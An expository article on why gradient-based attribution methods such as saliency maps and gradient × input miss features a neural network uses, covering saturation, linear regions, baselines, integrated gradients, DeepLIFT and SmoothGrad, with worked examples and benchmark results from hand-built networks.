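# Why gradient-based attributions miss features a neural network uses

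## What a derivative measures and what attribution asks

Feature attribution methods explain one output of a model by giving each feature, meaning a part of the input or an internal component, a number for how much it contributed. Many of these methods start from the gradient, the list of rates at which the output changes when each feature changes slightly. Gradients are popular because one backward pass through a neural network yields the rates for all features at once, whereas a direct test has to alter the features one at a time and rerun the network for each. The two approaches can give different results, because a network may depend heavily on a feature and still not respond to a small change in it. A method that relies on the gradient will then score that feature near zero.

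### The derivative as a linear approximation

For attribution, a network is a function f that takes a list of n numbers, x = (x₁, …, xₙ), and returns a single number, the score. The inputs can be the pixels of an image or the activations of an internal layer, since the rest of the network is a function of those activations. The network alternates weighted sums with nonlinear functions, usually the rectified linear unit, ReLU(z) = max(0, z), which keeps positive numbers and turns negative ones into zero. A classifier produces one raw score per class, called a logit. The softmax function converts the logits into probabilities by taking the exponential of each and dividing it by the sum of all the exponentials.

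The partial derivative of f with respect to one feature xᵢ is a limit. Change xᵢ by a small amount h, keep every other feature where it is, divide the change in the output by h, and let h shrink towards zero:

∂f/∂xᵢ = lim (h → 0) [f(x₁, …, xᵢ + h, …, xₙ) − f(x)] / h

The gradient, ∇f(x), is the list of all n partial derivatives at the point x. The lecture notes *Matrix Calculus (for Machine Learning and Beyond)* (Bright, Edelman and Johnson, 2025) treat the derivative as a linearisation, a linear rule that predicts the change in the output from a small change δ in the input, with an error that shrinks faster than δ does.

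f(x + δ) − f(x) = ∇f(x)·δ + o(‖δ‖)

The dot means multiplying each partial derivative by the change in its own feature and adding the products. The symbol o(‖δ‖) stands for any error whose ratio to the length of the step goes to zero as the step does. Only one linear rule satisfies this condition, because the difference between two such rules would be linear and also shrink faster than linearly, which is true only of the zero rule. The gradient is the best linear approximation to f near x in the sense that its error shrinks faster than the step, but this doesn't limit the error for a step of any particular size.

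Bright and colleagues give the example of f(x) = x² at x = 3, where the derivative is 6. A step of 0.0001 takes the function from 9 to 9.00060001. The linear approximation predicts 9.0006, so its error is 0.00000001, the square of the step. Over the whole distance from 3 down to 0, the same approximation predicts a change of −18, but the true change is −9. The derivative at 3 is correct, but it describes the function only near 3, and the slope falls steadily as x decreases to 0.

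Taylor's theorem puts a size on the miss. If f has continuous second derivatives, then

f(x + δ) = f(x) + ∇f(x)·δ + ½ δᵀH(x + tδ)δ

for some t between 0 and 1. Here H is the Hessian, the table of second derivatives, which describes how the gradient itself changes, and x + tδ is some point on the straight segment between the start and the end of the step. With a single variable the last term is half the second derivative at that point, times the square of the step. For x² the second derivative is 2 everywhere, so a step of length 3 gives an error of ½ × 2 × 9 = 9, as above. If the second derivative never exceeds some number M in size along the segment, the error cannot exceed ½Mδ². A gradient of zero therefore limits the effect of a real change in a feature only in combination with a limit on the curvature along the whole way, and the gradient at x does not supply one.

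### Exact inside a region, silent beyond it

In ReLU networks, the linear approximation given by the derivative is sometimes exact. *On the Local Complexity of Linear Regions in Deep ReLU Networks* (2024) explains that a ReLU network with fixed weights divides its input space into regions and computes one linear function on each. *Towards Robust, Locally Linear Deep Networks* (Lee, Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola, 2019) describes the network's state by its activation pattern, which records whether each neuron's input is positive or negative. As long as that pattern stays the same, each ReLU either copies its input or outputs zero, so the whole network computes a weighted sum of its inputs plus a constant. *Locally Linear Attributes of ReLU Neural Networks* (2020) makes explicit that the weights in that sum are the network's derivatives. The approximation therefore has no error for a step of any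 length that stays within the region.

Past the edge of the region, a different weighted sum applies. For example, at x = 2, the function f(x) = ReLU(x) + 2·ReLU(x − 1) has both units on, an output of 4 and a slope of 3. The region extends down to x = 1, where extrapolating from x = 2 gives the correct value, 4 − 3 = 1. Below 1 the second unit switches off and the slope drops to 1, so the function reaches 0 at x = 0, whereas extrapolating from x = 2 gives −2. The derivative at 2 would still be 3 if the function below x = 1 were replaced with any other function that joins up at that point.

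Lee and colleagues give a formula for the distance to the nearest edge. It is the smallest value, over all neurons, of the size of a neuron's input divided by the length of that input's gradient. In the example, the second unit receives 2 − 1 = 1, with slope 1, so the edge is at distance 1. They also prove that each region is convex, so the straight line between any two points in a region stays inside it. This gives a quick test for attribution. One can run the network on a baseline, the reference value that stands for a feature's absence, and compare its activation pattern with that of the original input. If they match, the gradient gives the exact effect of moving to the baseline.

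In trained networks, a match is unlikely unless the two points are very close. Hanin and Rolnick (2019), in *Complexity of Linear Regions in Deep Networks*, trained fully connected ReLU networks on MNIST handwritten digits to 95 to 98% test accuracy. They measured the distance from 10,000 sample points to the nearest edge of a linear region. Throughout training, the average distance stayed roughly between 0.4 and 1.5 divided by the number of neurons, or 0.002 to 0.008 for a network of 192 neurons. A straight line through the origin and a training image crossed about as many regions as the network had neurons. The origin is the all-zero input, which is also the most common baseline, so an attribution may have to account for many changes of slope between the baseline and the image.

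The gradient's error depends on how much the changes in slope add up to by the time the feature reaches its baseline, so counting the edges crossed is not enough to determine it. Crossing one edge switches one neuron on or off, which may hardly alter the overall slope in a large network. Language models also contain softmax and normalisation steps, which curve smoothly, and the Taylor remainder better describes the error they cause.

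### From gradients to explanations

Researchers adopted gradients as explanations before deep networks became dominant. In *How to Explain Individual Classification Decisions* (2009), Baehrens, Schroeter and colleagues defined the explanation vector of a data point as the gradient of the class probability at that point. The sign of each entry shows whether a small increase in the feature raises or lowers the probability, and its absolute value gives what they carefully call "the amount of influence in the change in prediction".

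Derivatives suit their main application, which was predicting whether chemical compounds cause mutations. They trained a Gaussian process classifier, a probabilistic model rather than a neural network, on counts of 142 molecular substructures. They then averaged the gradient for each substructure over 4,512 test compounds and ranked the substructures by that average. Nine of the ten substructures that chemists already knew to cause mutations ranked near the top, with a mean rank of 19, and the tenth ranked 81st. Five that chemists knew to have the opposite effect had a mean rank of 138. A chemist modifying a promising drug wants to know which alteration would change the prediction. This is close to what a derivative measures, although chemists add whole substructures rather than infinitesimal amounts of them.

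Baehrens and colleagues already raise the problem in the same paper's discussion. They ask, "What can we do, if the derivative is zero?" about a point at the centre of a cluster, where the class probability is at its maximum. They suggest looking at second derivatives in such a case, but concede that this does not help where the probability is flat.

Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, brought the idea to deep image classifiers. They approximated a class score by its first-order Taylor expansion around the image and displayed the magnitude of the derivative at each pixel as a saliency map. For colour images, they used the largest magnitude across the three channels. They differentiated the logit rather than the softmax probability, which, they note elsewhere, can also rise because the scores of other classes fall. They write that the magnitude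 of the derivative indicates "which pixels need to be changed the ..." to affect the class score the most. This accurately describes local sensitivity, at least for small changes.

Simonyan and colleagues go further in the next sentence of the paper, where they expect that "such pixels correspond to the object location in the image". This is an empirical guess, and they had some evidence for it. They entered the localisation task of the 2013 ImageNet competition with a method that used saliency maps to start a colour-based segmentation and had no training on object positions. Its error was 46.4%, counting an image as correct if any of five guesses was right. The winner, which did train on positions, had an error of 29.9%. So the bright pixels carry information about where the object is. The competition did not test the dark pixels, and Simonyan and colleagues warn that a map "might capture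 only the most discriminative part of an object".

*The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, a 2016 critique of the field's vocabulary, calls the saliency map "a local explanation only" and warns that moving a single pixel may produce a very different map. To address this instability, Lee and colleagues trained networks to have larger regions with a constant gradient. They observe that a stable gradient can still be large or small. Stability therefore keeps a map from changing abruptly, but it does not guarantee that a feature with a small derivative is unimportant.

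A different modification was to multiply. Shrikumar, Greenside and colleagues (2016), in *Not Just A Black Box*, found that saliency maps looked much better after multiplying the gradient by the input, and explained the product as a first-order estimate of "how the output would change if the input were set to zero". With a general baseline x′ the formula is

gradient × input for feature i = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) · ∂f/∂xᵢ

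A derivative is in units of output per unit of input. Multiplying it by the input gives gradient × input, which is in units of output and is meant to estimate the feature's finite effect. This effect is the output at the feature's present value minus the output at its baseline, so a positive effect means that the feature raises the score. For x² at 3, with a baseline of 0, gradient × input gives 18, but the finite effect is 9.

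In a ReLU network without bias terms (the constants that most networks add to their weighted sums), the gradient × input products sum exactly to the output, as Srinivas and Fleuret (2019) show in *Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization*. The proof uses the fact that doubling all inputs of such a network doubles its output. With biases, part of the output comes from them, and the sum falls short or overshoots. Even when the total is correct, an individual entry may not match the effect of setting that input to zero. For example, the function ReLU(x₁ − x₂) has no bias and equals 2 at the point (3, 1). Gradient × input assigns 3 to x₁ and −1 to x₂, which add up to 2. But setting x₁ to zero makes the argument negative, so the output drops from 2 to 0, a change of 2 rather than 3.

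Some methods that do not look like gradients behave the same way. Layer-wise relevance propagation, for instance, distributes the output score backward through the network, layer by layer, in proportion to each unit's contribution. Shrikumar and colleagues prove that in networks with piecewise linear activations, this method reduces to gradient × input if the calculation includes the bias terms.

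### Two questions about the same feature

The clearest statement of what separates a derivative from a contribution comes from Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Better Understanding of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Deep Neural Networks*. They distinguish local attribution, which describes the response to infinitesimally small changes around the input, from global attribution, which describes the effect of a feature relative to a baseline. Their example does not need a network. A linear model predicts an investor's total capital in ten years from two investments:

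C = 1.05·x₁ + 10·x₂

The derivatives of predicted capital with respect to the two investments are 1.05 and 10, so someone with one more dollar to invest should put it into the second, whatever the present amounts are. If the investor has put $100,000 into the first and $1,000 into the second, the predicted capital is $115,000. The first investment contributes $105,000 of this and the second $10,000, so the first contributes more even though the second has the larger derivative. (The paper gives the second contribution as $1,000, evidently a slip, since its total requires $10,000.)

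The investment model has no curvature, edge or approximation error, so the reversal cannot be a defect of the derivative. The rankings differ because local sensitivity measures where the next dollar would have the most effect, while the finite effect measures where the existing capital came from. The example also undermines part of the original case for saliency maps. Simonyan and colleagues motivated theirs with a linear model, where they thought it was easy to see that the size of a weight "defines the importance" of its pixel. If importance means contribution, judging by weight picks the wrong investment in our example. Judging by weight is less misleading for images, because pixels share one scale and have no real counterpart to an input of $100,000 next to one of $1,000.

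The finite effect depends on the baseline. Against a baseline of zero, the first investment matters more. But if we ask what the investor gained by putting $100,000 rather than $95,000 into the first investment, it accounts for $5,250, and the second, still compared with zero, accounts for more. Both baselines are valid, and which one to use depends on the question. A derivative doesn't require this choice, which is part of its appeal.

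Multiplying by the input solves the investment example because a linear model has the same slope everywhere. For other functions, Ancona and colleagues show that the effect of setting one feature to zero, with the others held fixed, equals the feature's value times the average of its partial derivative between zero and that value. For x² at 3, the slope rises from 0 to 6 and averages 3, so the effect is 3 × 3 = 9, which is correct. Gradient × input uses the slope at the input instead of this average. (Integrated gradients, covered in a later section, averages the slope while all features move together.) The quality of a gradient-based attribution therefore depends on whether the slope at the input is typical of the slopes between the input and the baseline.

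Gradient-based attributions sometimes predict how removing features changes a network's output. Ancona and colleagues removed random sets of features from the inputs of several networks and measured how well the attributions predicted the drop in output. On a fully connected digit classifier with tanh activations, which flatten out at both ends, gradient × input predicted the effect of removing single pixels better than the other gradient-based methods did. On a very shallow classifier of film reviews, all the methods they compared agreed, since the network behaved almost linearly. On Inception V3, a much larger image classifier, the gradient-based methods often got even the sign of an attribution wrong. These comparisons use zero as the baseline, and another baseline might change the results somewhat. Still, it would be hard to defend always trusting gradients or always dismissing them on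 this evidence.

Srinivas and Fleuret prove that one map cannot, in general, describe both a network's local sensitivity and its features' contributions to the output, even under fairly weak definitions of the two. Their local requirement is that the map stay the same throughout a linear region. Their global requirement is that the map and the input together suffice to recover the output. A linear function of D features has D weights and a constant, and a map with only D entries cannot in general encode all D + 1 parameters. The result does not apply to networks without biases, because their gradient meets both requirements. But recovering the total is a weaker requirement than getting each feature's effect right, as the example of ReLU(x₁ − x₂) shows.

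### When the derivative is small and the effect is large

A feature's derivative and its finite effect can each be small or large, in any combination. The table gives a one-line function for each of the four combinations, at x = 1 with a baseline of 0.

| | Small finite effect | Large finite effect |
|---|---|---|
| **Large derivative** | f(x) = x² − x: derivative 1, effect 0 | f(x) = x: derivative 1, effect 1 |
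| **Small derivative** | f(x) = 1: derivative 0, effect 0 | f(x) = 2x − x²: derivative 0, effect 1 |

For f(x) = x and for a constant function, the derivative at x = 1 matches the effect of removing the feature by setting x to 0. For x² − x, the output is sensitive to a small change at x = 1, but removing the feature leaves the output unchanged, so a saliency map would highlight a feature with no net effect. The function 2x − x² gives a false negative. Its output rises from 0 to 1 as x rises from 0 to 1, but its slope at x = 1 is zero, so a gradient-based attribution method would score the feature near zero despite its large effect.

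In the investment example, the first investment had a small derivative compared with the second, and multiplying by the amount invested restored its rank. Here the derivative is zero, so multiplying it by the input still gives zero. Gradient × input therefore misses the feature, as the plain gradient does, and no other rescaling will recover it. An attribution method needs information from other points on the path from the input to the baseline to detect the feature.

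The derivative of zero at x = 1 is correct, because a very small change in the feature there leaves 2x − x² almost unchanged. The gradient is the right tool for measuring this kind of sensitivity. Ancona and colleagues mention adversarial perturbations, which are minimal changes to an input that cause a network to misclassify it, and an attacker looking for one has good reason to follow the gradient. The mistake is to conclude from a small derivative that the network does not use the feature.

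Shrikumar and colleagues built DNA sequences 200 letters long and trained a convolutional network to recognise those that contained two patterns, GATA and CAGATG. Sequences with only one of the patterns belonged to the other class, so the network needed information about both to solve the task reliably. Its area under the ROC curve was 0.907, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. On a sequence that the network classified correctly, gradient × input missed the GATA pattern, while DeepLIFT, the method that the paper introduces, gave large scores to both patterns. DeepLIFT compares each neuron's activation with its activation on a reference input. The evidence that the network relied on GATA is somewhat indirect, because it comes from the way the task was set up and not from deleting the pattern and running the network again. The paper's explanation for the missed pattern is that a ReLU has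 a gradient of zero when it is not firing, "and yet a ReLU that does not fire can still carry information".

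## A unit whose output has stopped rising

A network needs only one hidden unit to lose a feature in this way. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, give the example

f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x)

with a baseline of 0 and an input of 2. Up to x = 1 the hidden unit is on and the function equals x. Beyond 1 the unit is off and the function stays at 1. The feature's finite effect is f(2) − f(0) = 1, which is the entire output. But the derivative at 2 is 0, and gradient × input is 2 × 0 = 0.

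This is saturation, where the output no longer changes with a feature that changed it earlier. The hidden unit outputs 1 at the baseline and 0 at the input. The last layer subtracts this value from 1, so the network's output rises from 0 to 1 as the unit switches off. The backward pass multiplies the gradient by the slope of the ReLU, which is 0 when the unit is off, so the gradient at the input is also 0.

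Several methods that alter the backward pass also return 0. Deconvolution and guided backpropagation discard negative signals at each ReLU (Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje, 2017, *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences*), and the signal that reaches this unit is −1. Layer-wise relevance propagation divides the output of 1 between the constant in the last layer and the hidden unit. Because the unit contributes nothing to the sum, the method assigns the whole output to the constant. Sundararajan and colleagues say that this method and DeepLIFT avoid the problem by using a baseline, but the basic rule of layer-wise relevance propagation does not avoid it here.

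### The Sensitivity axiom and integrated gradients

Sundararajan and colleagues turned the example into a requirement. Part (a) of their Sensitivity axiom requires an attribution method to give a feature a nonzero score if an input and a baseline differ only in that feature and the network gives them different outputs. Part (b) requires a score of zero for any feature on which the function does not depend. Gradients satisfy (b) but violate (a). The axiom's name is slightly misleading, because it concerns the effect of a finite change in the input rather than local sensitivity.

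Part (a) is a weak demand, since a score of 0.001 would meet it in the example. Completeness asks for more: the attributions must add up to the output at the input minus the output at the baseline. Sundararajan and colleagues designed integrated gradients to have this property. The method draws a straight line from the baseline x′ to the input x, averages each partial derivative along it and multiplies the average by the change in that feature:

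IGᵢ(x) = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) · ∫₀¹ ∂f/∂xᵢ (x′ + α(x − x′)) dα

The number α runs from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the input. In the example, the slope is 1 on the first half of the line and 0 on the second, so the average slope is ½. Multiplying this average by the input's change of 2 gives 1, which is the finite effect.

Completeness follows from the fundamental theorem of calculus. Let g(α) = f(x′ + α(x − x′)) be the output along the line, so that g(0) = f(x′) and g(1) = f(x). By the chain rule,

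g′(α) = Σᵢ (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) · ∂f/∂xᵢ (x′ + α(x − x′))

Integrating the right-hand side from 0 to 1 gives the sum of all the integrated gradients. Integrating the left-hand side gives g(1) − g(0), so

Σᵢ IGᵢ(x) = f(x) − f(x′)

A ReLU has no derivative at its corner, but a line crossing the linear regions meets only finitely many corners. The theorem holds on each stretch between them, and because f is continuous, the changes over these stretches add up to the total change. This implies part (a) of Sensitivity. If only one feature differs from the baseline, every other feature scores zero because its difference is zero, so the score of the one that differs equals the whole change in output.

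Because the example has only one feature, any complete method must give it a score of 1, and running the network twice and subtracting the outputs gives the same answer. The example proves that gradients can miss a feature, but it hardly tests how integrated gradients divides credit among many features. Any other smooth path from the baseline to the input would also give a complete attribution, but would divide the credit differently. Sundararajan and colleagues defend the straight line on grounds of symmetry. If two features play interchangeable roles and have equal values in both the input and the baseline, the straight line always gives them equal scores, and it is the only single path that does so for every function.

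### The error from taking too few steps

Software replaces the integral with a sum over m points on the line. Sundararajan and colleagues use equal steps and evaluate the gradient at the far end of each one. With five steps in the example, those points are 0.4, 0.8, 1.2, 1.6 and 2. The slopes there are 1, 1, 0, 0 and 0, so the average is 0.4 and the attribution is 0.8. The outputs at the two ends of the line differ by 1, so the numerical error is 0.2. With a single step, the only point is the input, and the sum reduces to gradient × input.

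A smooth function can also saturate without ever becoming completely flat. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026), a survey of attribution methods, uses the example f(x) = 1 − e^(−5x) at x = 1 with a baseline of 0. The function rises by 0.993 between the baseline and the input, but its derivative at x = 1 is 5e^(−5), or about 0.034, so gradient × input recovers only 3% of the rise. Integrating the derivative from 0 to 1 recovers all of it. Adding the second-order Taylor term at x = 1 raises the score only to 0.118, because almost all the curvature lies near the baseline and the second derivative at x = 1 is also small.

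The smooth function needs more steps because most of its rise happens in a short stretch at the start of the line. The table gives the sum for both functions, with the slope of a ReLU at exactly zero set to 0, as is usual in software.

| Steps | 1 − ReLU(1 − x), input 2 | 1 − e^(−5x), input 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (gradient × input) | 0 | 0.034 |
| 5 | 0.800 | 0.578 |
| 20 | 0.900 | 0.874 |
| 50 | 0.960 | 0.944 |
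| 300 | 0.993 | 0.985 |
| Exact | 1 | 0.993 |

Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 steps usually bring the sum to within 5% of the integral, though they used 100 to 1,000 for a translation system because it was so nonlinear. They advise comparing the total of the attributions with the difference in output and adding steps if the two differ. This check takes little computation, but attributions can pass it and still be wrong. For example, the function min(1, x₁) − min(1, x₂) is 0 at both the point (2, 2) and the baseline (0, 0). Gradient × input gives each feature a score of 0 at (2, 2), so the total matches the difference in output even though the true contributions are 1 and −1.

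### Finite differences and noisy copies

DeepLIFT also returns 1, without following a path. It uses the activations on the reference input to replace the slope of each nonlinear unit with a ratio of differences. Under its rescale rule, a unit with one input gets the multiplier

m = (change in the unit's output) / (change in the unit's input)

In the example, the input to the ReLU falls from 1 at the baseline to −1, a change of −2. Its output falls from 1 to 0, a change of −1, so the multiplier is ½. The weights before and after the unit are both −1, so the product of the weights and the multiplier is ½. Multiplying this by the change of 2 in x gives a score of 1. Ordinary backpropagation does the same multiplication with 0 in place of ½. Shrikumar and colleagues show that multipliers follow a chain rule, so a single backward pass gives the scores for every feature.

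Integrated gradients also gave ½, by averaging. The two methods must agree in a chain with one unit per layer, because the intermediate differences cancel and leave the change in output divided by the change in x. In wider networks they can give different results, and DeepLIFT's scores may differ between two networks that compute the same function with different internal units. Sundararajan and colleagues consider this a defect. Integrated gradients depends only on the function, but it needs tens or hundreds of backward passes, while DeepLIFT needs one.

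SmoothGrad averages too, but around the input instead of along a line to the baseline. Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017), in *SmoothGrad*, define it as the mean gradient over n copies of the input with random Gaussian noise added:

SG(x) = (1/n) · Σₖ ∇f(x + εₖ), where each εₖ has standard deviation σ

SmoothGrad averages the gradients from several noisy copies of an image to clean up saliency maps, whose values can fluctuate sharply between images that look identical to a person. "SmoothGrad: removing noise by adding noise" lists saturation as a separate problem, which other methods address. Still, some of the noisy copies may land outside the region where the unit's output is flat, so the average might pick up a feature that the plain gradient misses.

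In the example, SmoothGrad gives x only a small attribution. The slope at a noisy copy is 1 if the copy is below 1 and 0 otherwise, so the expected average slope is the probability that the noise is less than −1. This probability is about 0.02 for σ = 0.5 and 0.16 for σ = 1. Smilkov and colleagues found that noise of 10 to 20% of the range of input values gave the best maps. If x ranges from 0 to 2, σ is then between 0.2 and 0.4, and the expected average is at most 0.006. They also found that using more than 50 copies changed the maps little. With 50 copies and σ = 0.5, SmoothGrad returns exactly 0 about a third of the time, because none of the copies is below 1.

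More noise does not lead to the right answer. As σ grows, the average gradient approaches ½, and multiplying ½ by the change of 2 gives 1, which matches the finite effect only by coincidence. For an input of 4, the average also approaches ½, so the product approaches 2, but the finite effect is still 1. Sarpong and Commey point out that the average is the exact gradient of a blurred version of f. It is therefore still a derivative at one point, and it stays small unless the blur is wide enough to reach the slope.

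### Explaining the logit

Classifiers often end with a function that itself saturates. If y is the logit and p = 1/(1 + e^(−y)) is the probability, the slope of p with respect to y is p(1 − p), which is about 0.00005 at y = 10. Every feature then has a tiny gradient simply because the classifier is confident. Differentiating y instead of p removes the factor p(1 − p).

Differentiating the logit instead of the probability avoids the final squashing function, but it cannot restore a signal lost earlier in the network. Suppose the logit is 20·f(x) − 10, where f(x) is again 1 − ReLU(1 − x). Raising x from 0 to 2 raises the logit from −10 to 10 and the probability from nearly 0 to nearly 1. But the derivative of the logit at x = 2 is 20 × 0 = 0, because the hidden unit is flat there.

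Logits are also preferable for methods that cope with saturation, because scores for a probability are hard to compare across input examples. In a 2016 illustration from Shrikumar and colleagues, a sigmoid receives the sum of two inputs, both with a baseline of 0. If one input is 100 and the other is 0, the first gets a score of 0.5, the whole rise in probability from 0.5 to 1. If both are 100, each gets 0.25, although each still adds 100 to the logit. With several classes, a feature that raises all the logits equally has no effect on the softmax probabilities, so the 2017 version of DeepLIFT subtracts the feature's average contribution across the classes.

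### Whether zero is the right answer

A gradient of zero at x = 2 is defensible. Any x above 1 gives the same output, so in one sense the feature does not matter. Likewise, a plant that needs one litre of water a day and gets two will grow just as well on slightly less.

The disagreement is about whether an attribution should measure the effect of a small change to the input or the effect of moving from a baseline to the input. Integrated gradients and DeepLIFT use a baseline. Because the function is flat above 1, they give a positive score only if the baseline is below 1. For a baseline b between 0 and 1, both give 1 − b, the change in output from the baseline to the input. With a baseline of 1.5, integrated gradients gives 0 because the slope is 0 all the way from 1.5 to 2, and DeepLIFT gives 0 because the ReLU is off at both points.

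The defence works for the plain gradient but fails for gradient × input, which usually has a baseline of zero, even if the user didn't choose one. Setting x to zero lowers the output by 1, so the gradient × input estimate of 0 is wrong.

An analyst could pick the result by choosing the baseline. Sarpong and Commey regard dependence on the baseline as correct behaviour, and see a failure only if researchers do not state their baseline or present the result as canonical. Their view is persuasive for the one-feature example, where each baseline has a single correct finite effect, but less so for images, because it is unclear what the absence of a pixel would be. Sundararajan and colleagues recommend a baseline that contains no signal and gives a network output near zero, such as a black image. They warn that a near-zero output alone is not enough, because an adversarially altered photograph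 can also produce one, and traces of the alteration would then appear in the attribution.

A black baseline also produces a false negative. Smilkov and colleagues describe a classifier that correctly recognises a black ball on a white background. If black is encoded as 0, any map that multiplies by the pixel value gives the ball zero attribution. Integrated gradients with a black baseline does the same, however many steps it uses, because xᵢ − x′ᵢ is zero for every pixel of the ball. For DNA sequences, Shrikumar and colleagues used the average frequencies of the four letters as a reference, or averaged the scores over shuffled copies of the sequence. Averaging over several baselines makes a feature less likely to equal its reference, but the scores then describe an average of several comparisons.

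### Networks built to saturate

Tests on one-line functions don't show whether the repairs work in a larger network. Testing them on a trained network is difficult because researchers rarely know which features it uses. Hao (2020), in *Evaluating Attribution Methods using White-Box LSTMs*, avoided this problem by setting all of an LSTM's weights by hand. An LSTM is a recurrent network that reads a sequence one symbol at a time and keeps a memory. Sigmoid gates control how much the network keeps, writes and outputs, and a tanh function keeps the values it writes between −1 and 1. Both functions flatten at their extremes, and Shrikumar and colleagues had warned in 2016 that the gates would cause problems for gradients.

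One of Hao's networks decides whether a string of the letters a, b, c and d contains ab, bc, cd or dc, with other letters allowed in between. It has seven counters. Four count how often each letter occurs, and the other three, which determine the output, count the b's, c's and d's that complete one of the pairs. Each count goes up by tanh(u), and u sets how saturated the tanh is. At u = 0.7, a count goes up by 0.604 and the tanh has a slope of 0.64. At u = 8, the count goes up by 1.000 to three decimal places and the slope is less than a millionth. The network classifies strings the same way at both settings.

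Hao computed attributions for the string accb, which contains ab. Removing either the a or the b would change the answer, while the two c's are irrelevant. At u = 8, gradient × input gave all four letters a score of zero. Integrated gradients, with a baseline of all zeros, still gave nonzero scores at u = 64, the highest setting. These attributions are for the logit, so the final squashing did not contribute to the failure of gradient × input.

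Integrated gradients avoided the blank map, but as u rose, its score for a fell and its score for b rose, even though the network needs both letters equally. Hao objects that the maps at 8, 16 and 64 differ visibly although the three networks are nearly identical, with increments that differ by less than 0.001. The networks are nearly identical on actual strings, but integrated gradients depends on their behaviour along the line from the baseline to the input, at points that correspond to no string. At 5% of the way along that line, tanh(8 × 0.05) is 0.38 and tanh(64 × 0.05) is 0.997. A steep rise also makes the numerical sum harder to compute accurately. For tanh(64x) with an input of 1 and a baseline of 0, twenty steps give 0.02 instead of 1.

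Hao compared the methods at a moderate setting, u = 0.7, by removing the highest-scoring letter, recomputing the scores and repeating until the string contained none of the four pairs. A good method should remove few letters. Over 100 random strings, integrated gradients removed 47.5% of the letters on average, close to the minimum possible, 42.7%. Layer-wise relevance propagation removed 64.3% and gradient × input 65.7%. The plain gradient removed 97.8%, slightly worse than choosing letters at random.

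The ranking did not hold for another network for the same task. That network simulates a finite-state machine, storing its current state and the latest letter instead of counts. Integrated gradients removed 94.9% there, barely better than chance. Occlusion, which sets one letter at a time to zero and measures the change, removed 52.6%.

All the gradient-based methods, including integrated gradients, gave only zero scores for a network that predicts the next closing bracket. The network stores the open brackets in a stack and updates the top item through an extremely steep tanh. Hao attributes the zeros to saturation. But exact integrated gradients must add up to the change in the logit between the baseline and the string. If the logit changes, the numerical sum must have missed a very narrow rise. Checking whether the scores add up to that change, known as the completeness check, would reveal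 the error.

Layer-wise relevance propagation did find the matching bracket in that network, whenever there was one. It failed in a simpler network that checks whether a string has more a's than b's. This network adds to a single counter for each a and subtracts for each b. After equal numbers of a's and b's, the counter is back at zero and passes no relevance to the earlier letters. Hao tested 1,000 strings that each begin with such a balanced stretch, varying how fully the gates saturate. At one setting, the network was 100% accurate, and every letter received zero relevance in 22% of the balanced stretches. At a more saturated setting, the network was just as accurate, but the share rose to 99.8%.

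### Newer tests on known mechanisms

In *XAI-Units*, Lee, Wong and colleagues (2025) assembled a larger set of small networks with hand-set weights, each built to show one kind of behaviour. They derived the correct scores by setting inputs to a baseline, and measured each method's mean squared error. On a network that computes a logical OR, gradient × input had an error of 3.287, while integrated gradients and DeepLIFT had none. On a network for which a feature value of zero is informative, gradient × input had an error of 11.899, and the other two again had none. This second error probably comes from gradient × input's implicit baseline of zero, since multiplying the gradient by a feature value of zero always gives a score of zero.

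The differences were much smaller in networks that Lee, Wong and colleagues trained on the same tasks. For OR, gradient × input had an error of 0.066 and integrated gradients 0.034. In 2017, Shrikumar and colleagues compared methods on a digit classifier that was 99.2% accurate. They erased the pixels that each method ranked as favouring the original digit over another, and measured how far the classifier shifted towards the other digit. Integrated gradients did about as well as gradient × input, and they took this as a sign that saturation is uncommon on this dataset. Networks with hand-set weights can show that a failure is possible, but they are probably a poor guide to how often it happens.

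The hand-built tests also revealed a programming error in the attribution library Captum, which applied DeepLIFT's multi-class correction to the softmax outputs instead of the logits. One network had features that raise every logit equally and should therefore score zero. Captum's default had an error of 62.9 on a measure that penalises scores for such features, and applying the correction to the logits reduced this to zero.

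Lee, Wong and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct to answer with one fixed token whenever a trigger word appears in the prompt. In the version trained to do this most reliably, removing tokens one at a time put all the attribution on the trigger. Integrated gradients put an average of 4% there, the lowest of the five methods they tried. They suggest that the cause is the straight path that integrated gradients follows between inputs, because a point halfway between two tokens is not a token. They did not test this explanation, but it fits the instability in Hao's LSTMs, where the scores also depended on inputs that no string could produce.

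Gradient × input, integrated gradients and DeepLIFT all had the same error, 0.175, on one of the hand-built networks. In this network, one feature cancels the effect of another, which holds a hidden ReLU at zero, so both features score zero. Integrated gradients averages the slope along a line, which helps only if the slope is nonzero somewhere on that line. A method that adds the features in random orders, and so sometimes adds the canceled feature before the one that cancels it, reduced the error to 0.055.

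## Features that act in combination or at a peak

A derivative can also be zero at the top of a peak, where the slope changes from positive to negative, even though the output falls on both sides. The earlier false negative, 2x − x² at x = 1 with a baseline of 0, is an example, since the function equals 1 − (x − 1)² and so peaks at x = 1. A model could learn such a peak for any feature with a best value, such as the dose of a drug that is harmful in large amounts.

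Baehrens and colleagues suggested looking at second derivatives at a maximum, and here that works. With Δ = x − x′, the second-order estimate of the finite effect is

f(x) − f(x′) ≈ f′(x)·Δ − ½·f″(x)·Δ²

The second derivative is −2 and Δ is 1, so the estimate is 0 + 1 = 1. This is exact because a quadratic function has no higher-order terms. On other peaks, the second derivative still reveals the feature, but the estimate of its effect can be inaccurate. The bell curve exp(−(x − 1)²/2s²) also peaks at x = 1, and the estimate for a baseline of 0 is 1/(2s²). For a wide bell with s = 2, this gives 0.125, close to the true effect of 0.118. For a narrow bell with s = 0.25, it gives 8, but the true effect is just under 1.

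Higher derivatives don't help with saturation in a ReLU network. For the saturated unit 1 − ReLU(1 − x) at x = 2, the gradient and all higher derivatives are zero. An expansion of any order therefore predicts an output of 1 everywhere, and local information can't distinguish the function from a constant. Higher derivatives can help when saturation is smooth. For 1 − e^(−5x) at x = 1, they contain the rise that the gradient misses, but an expansion needs eight derivatives to recover 90% of it.

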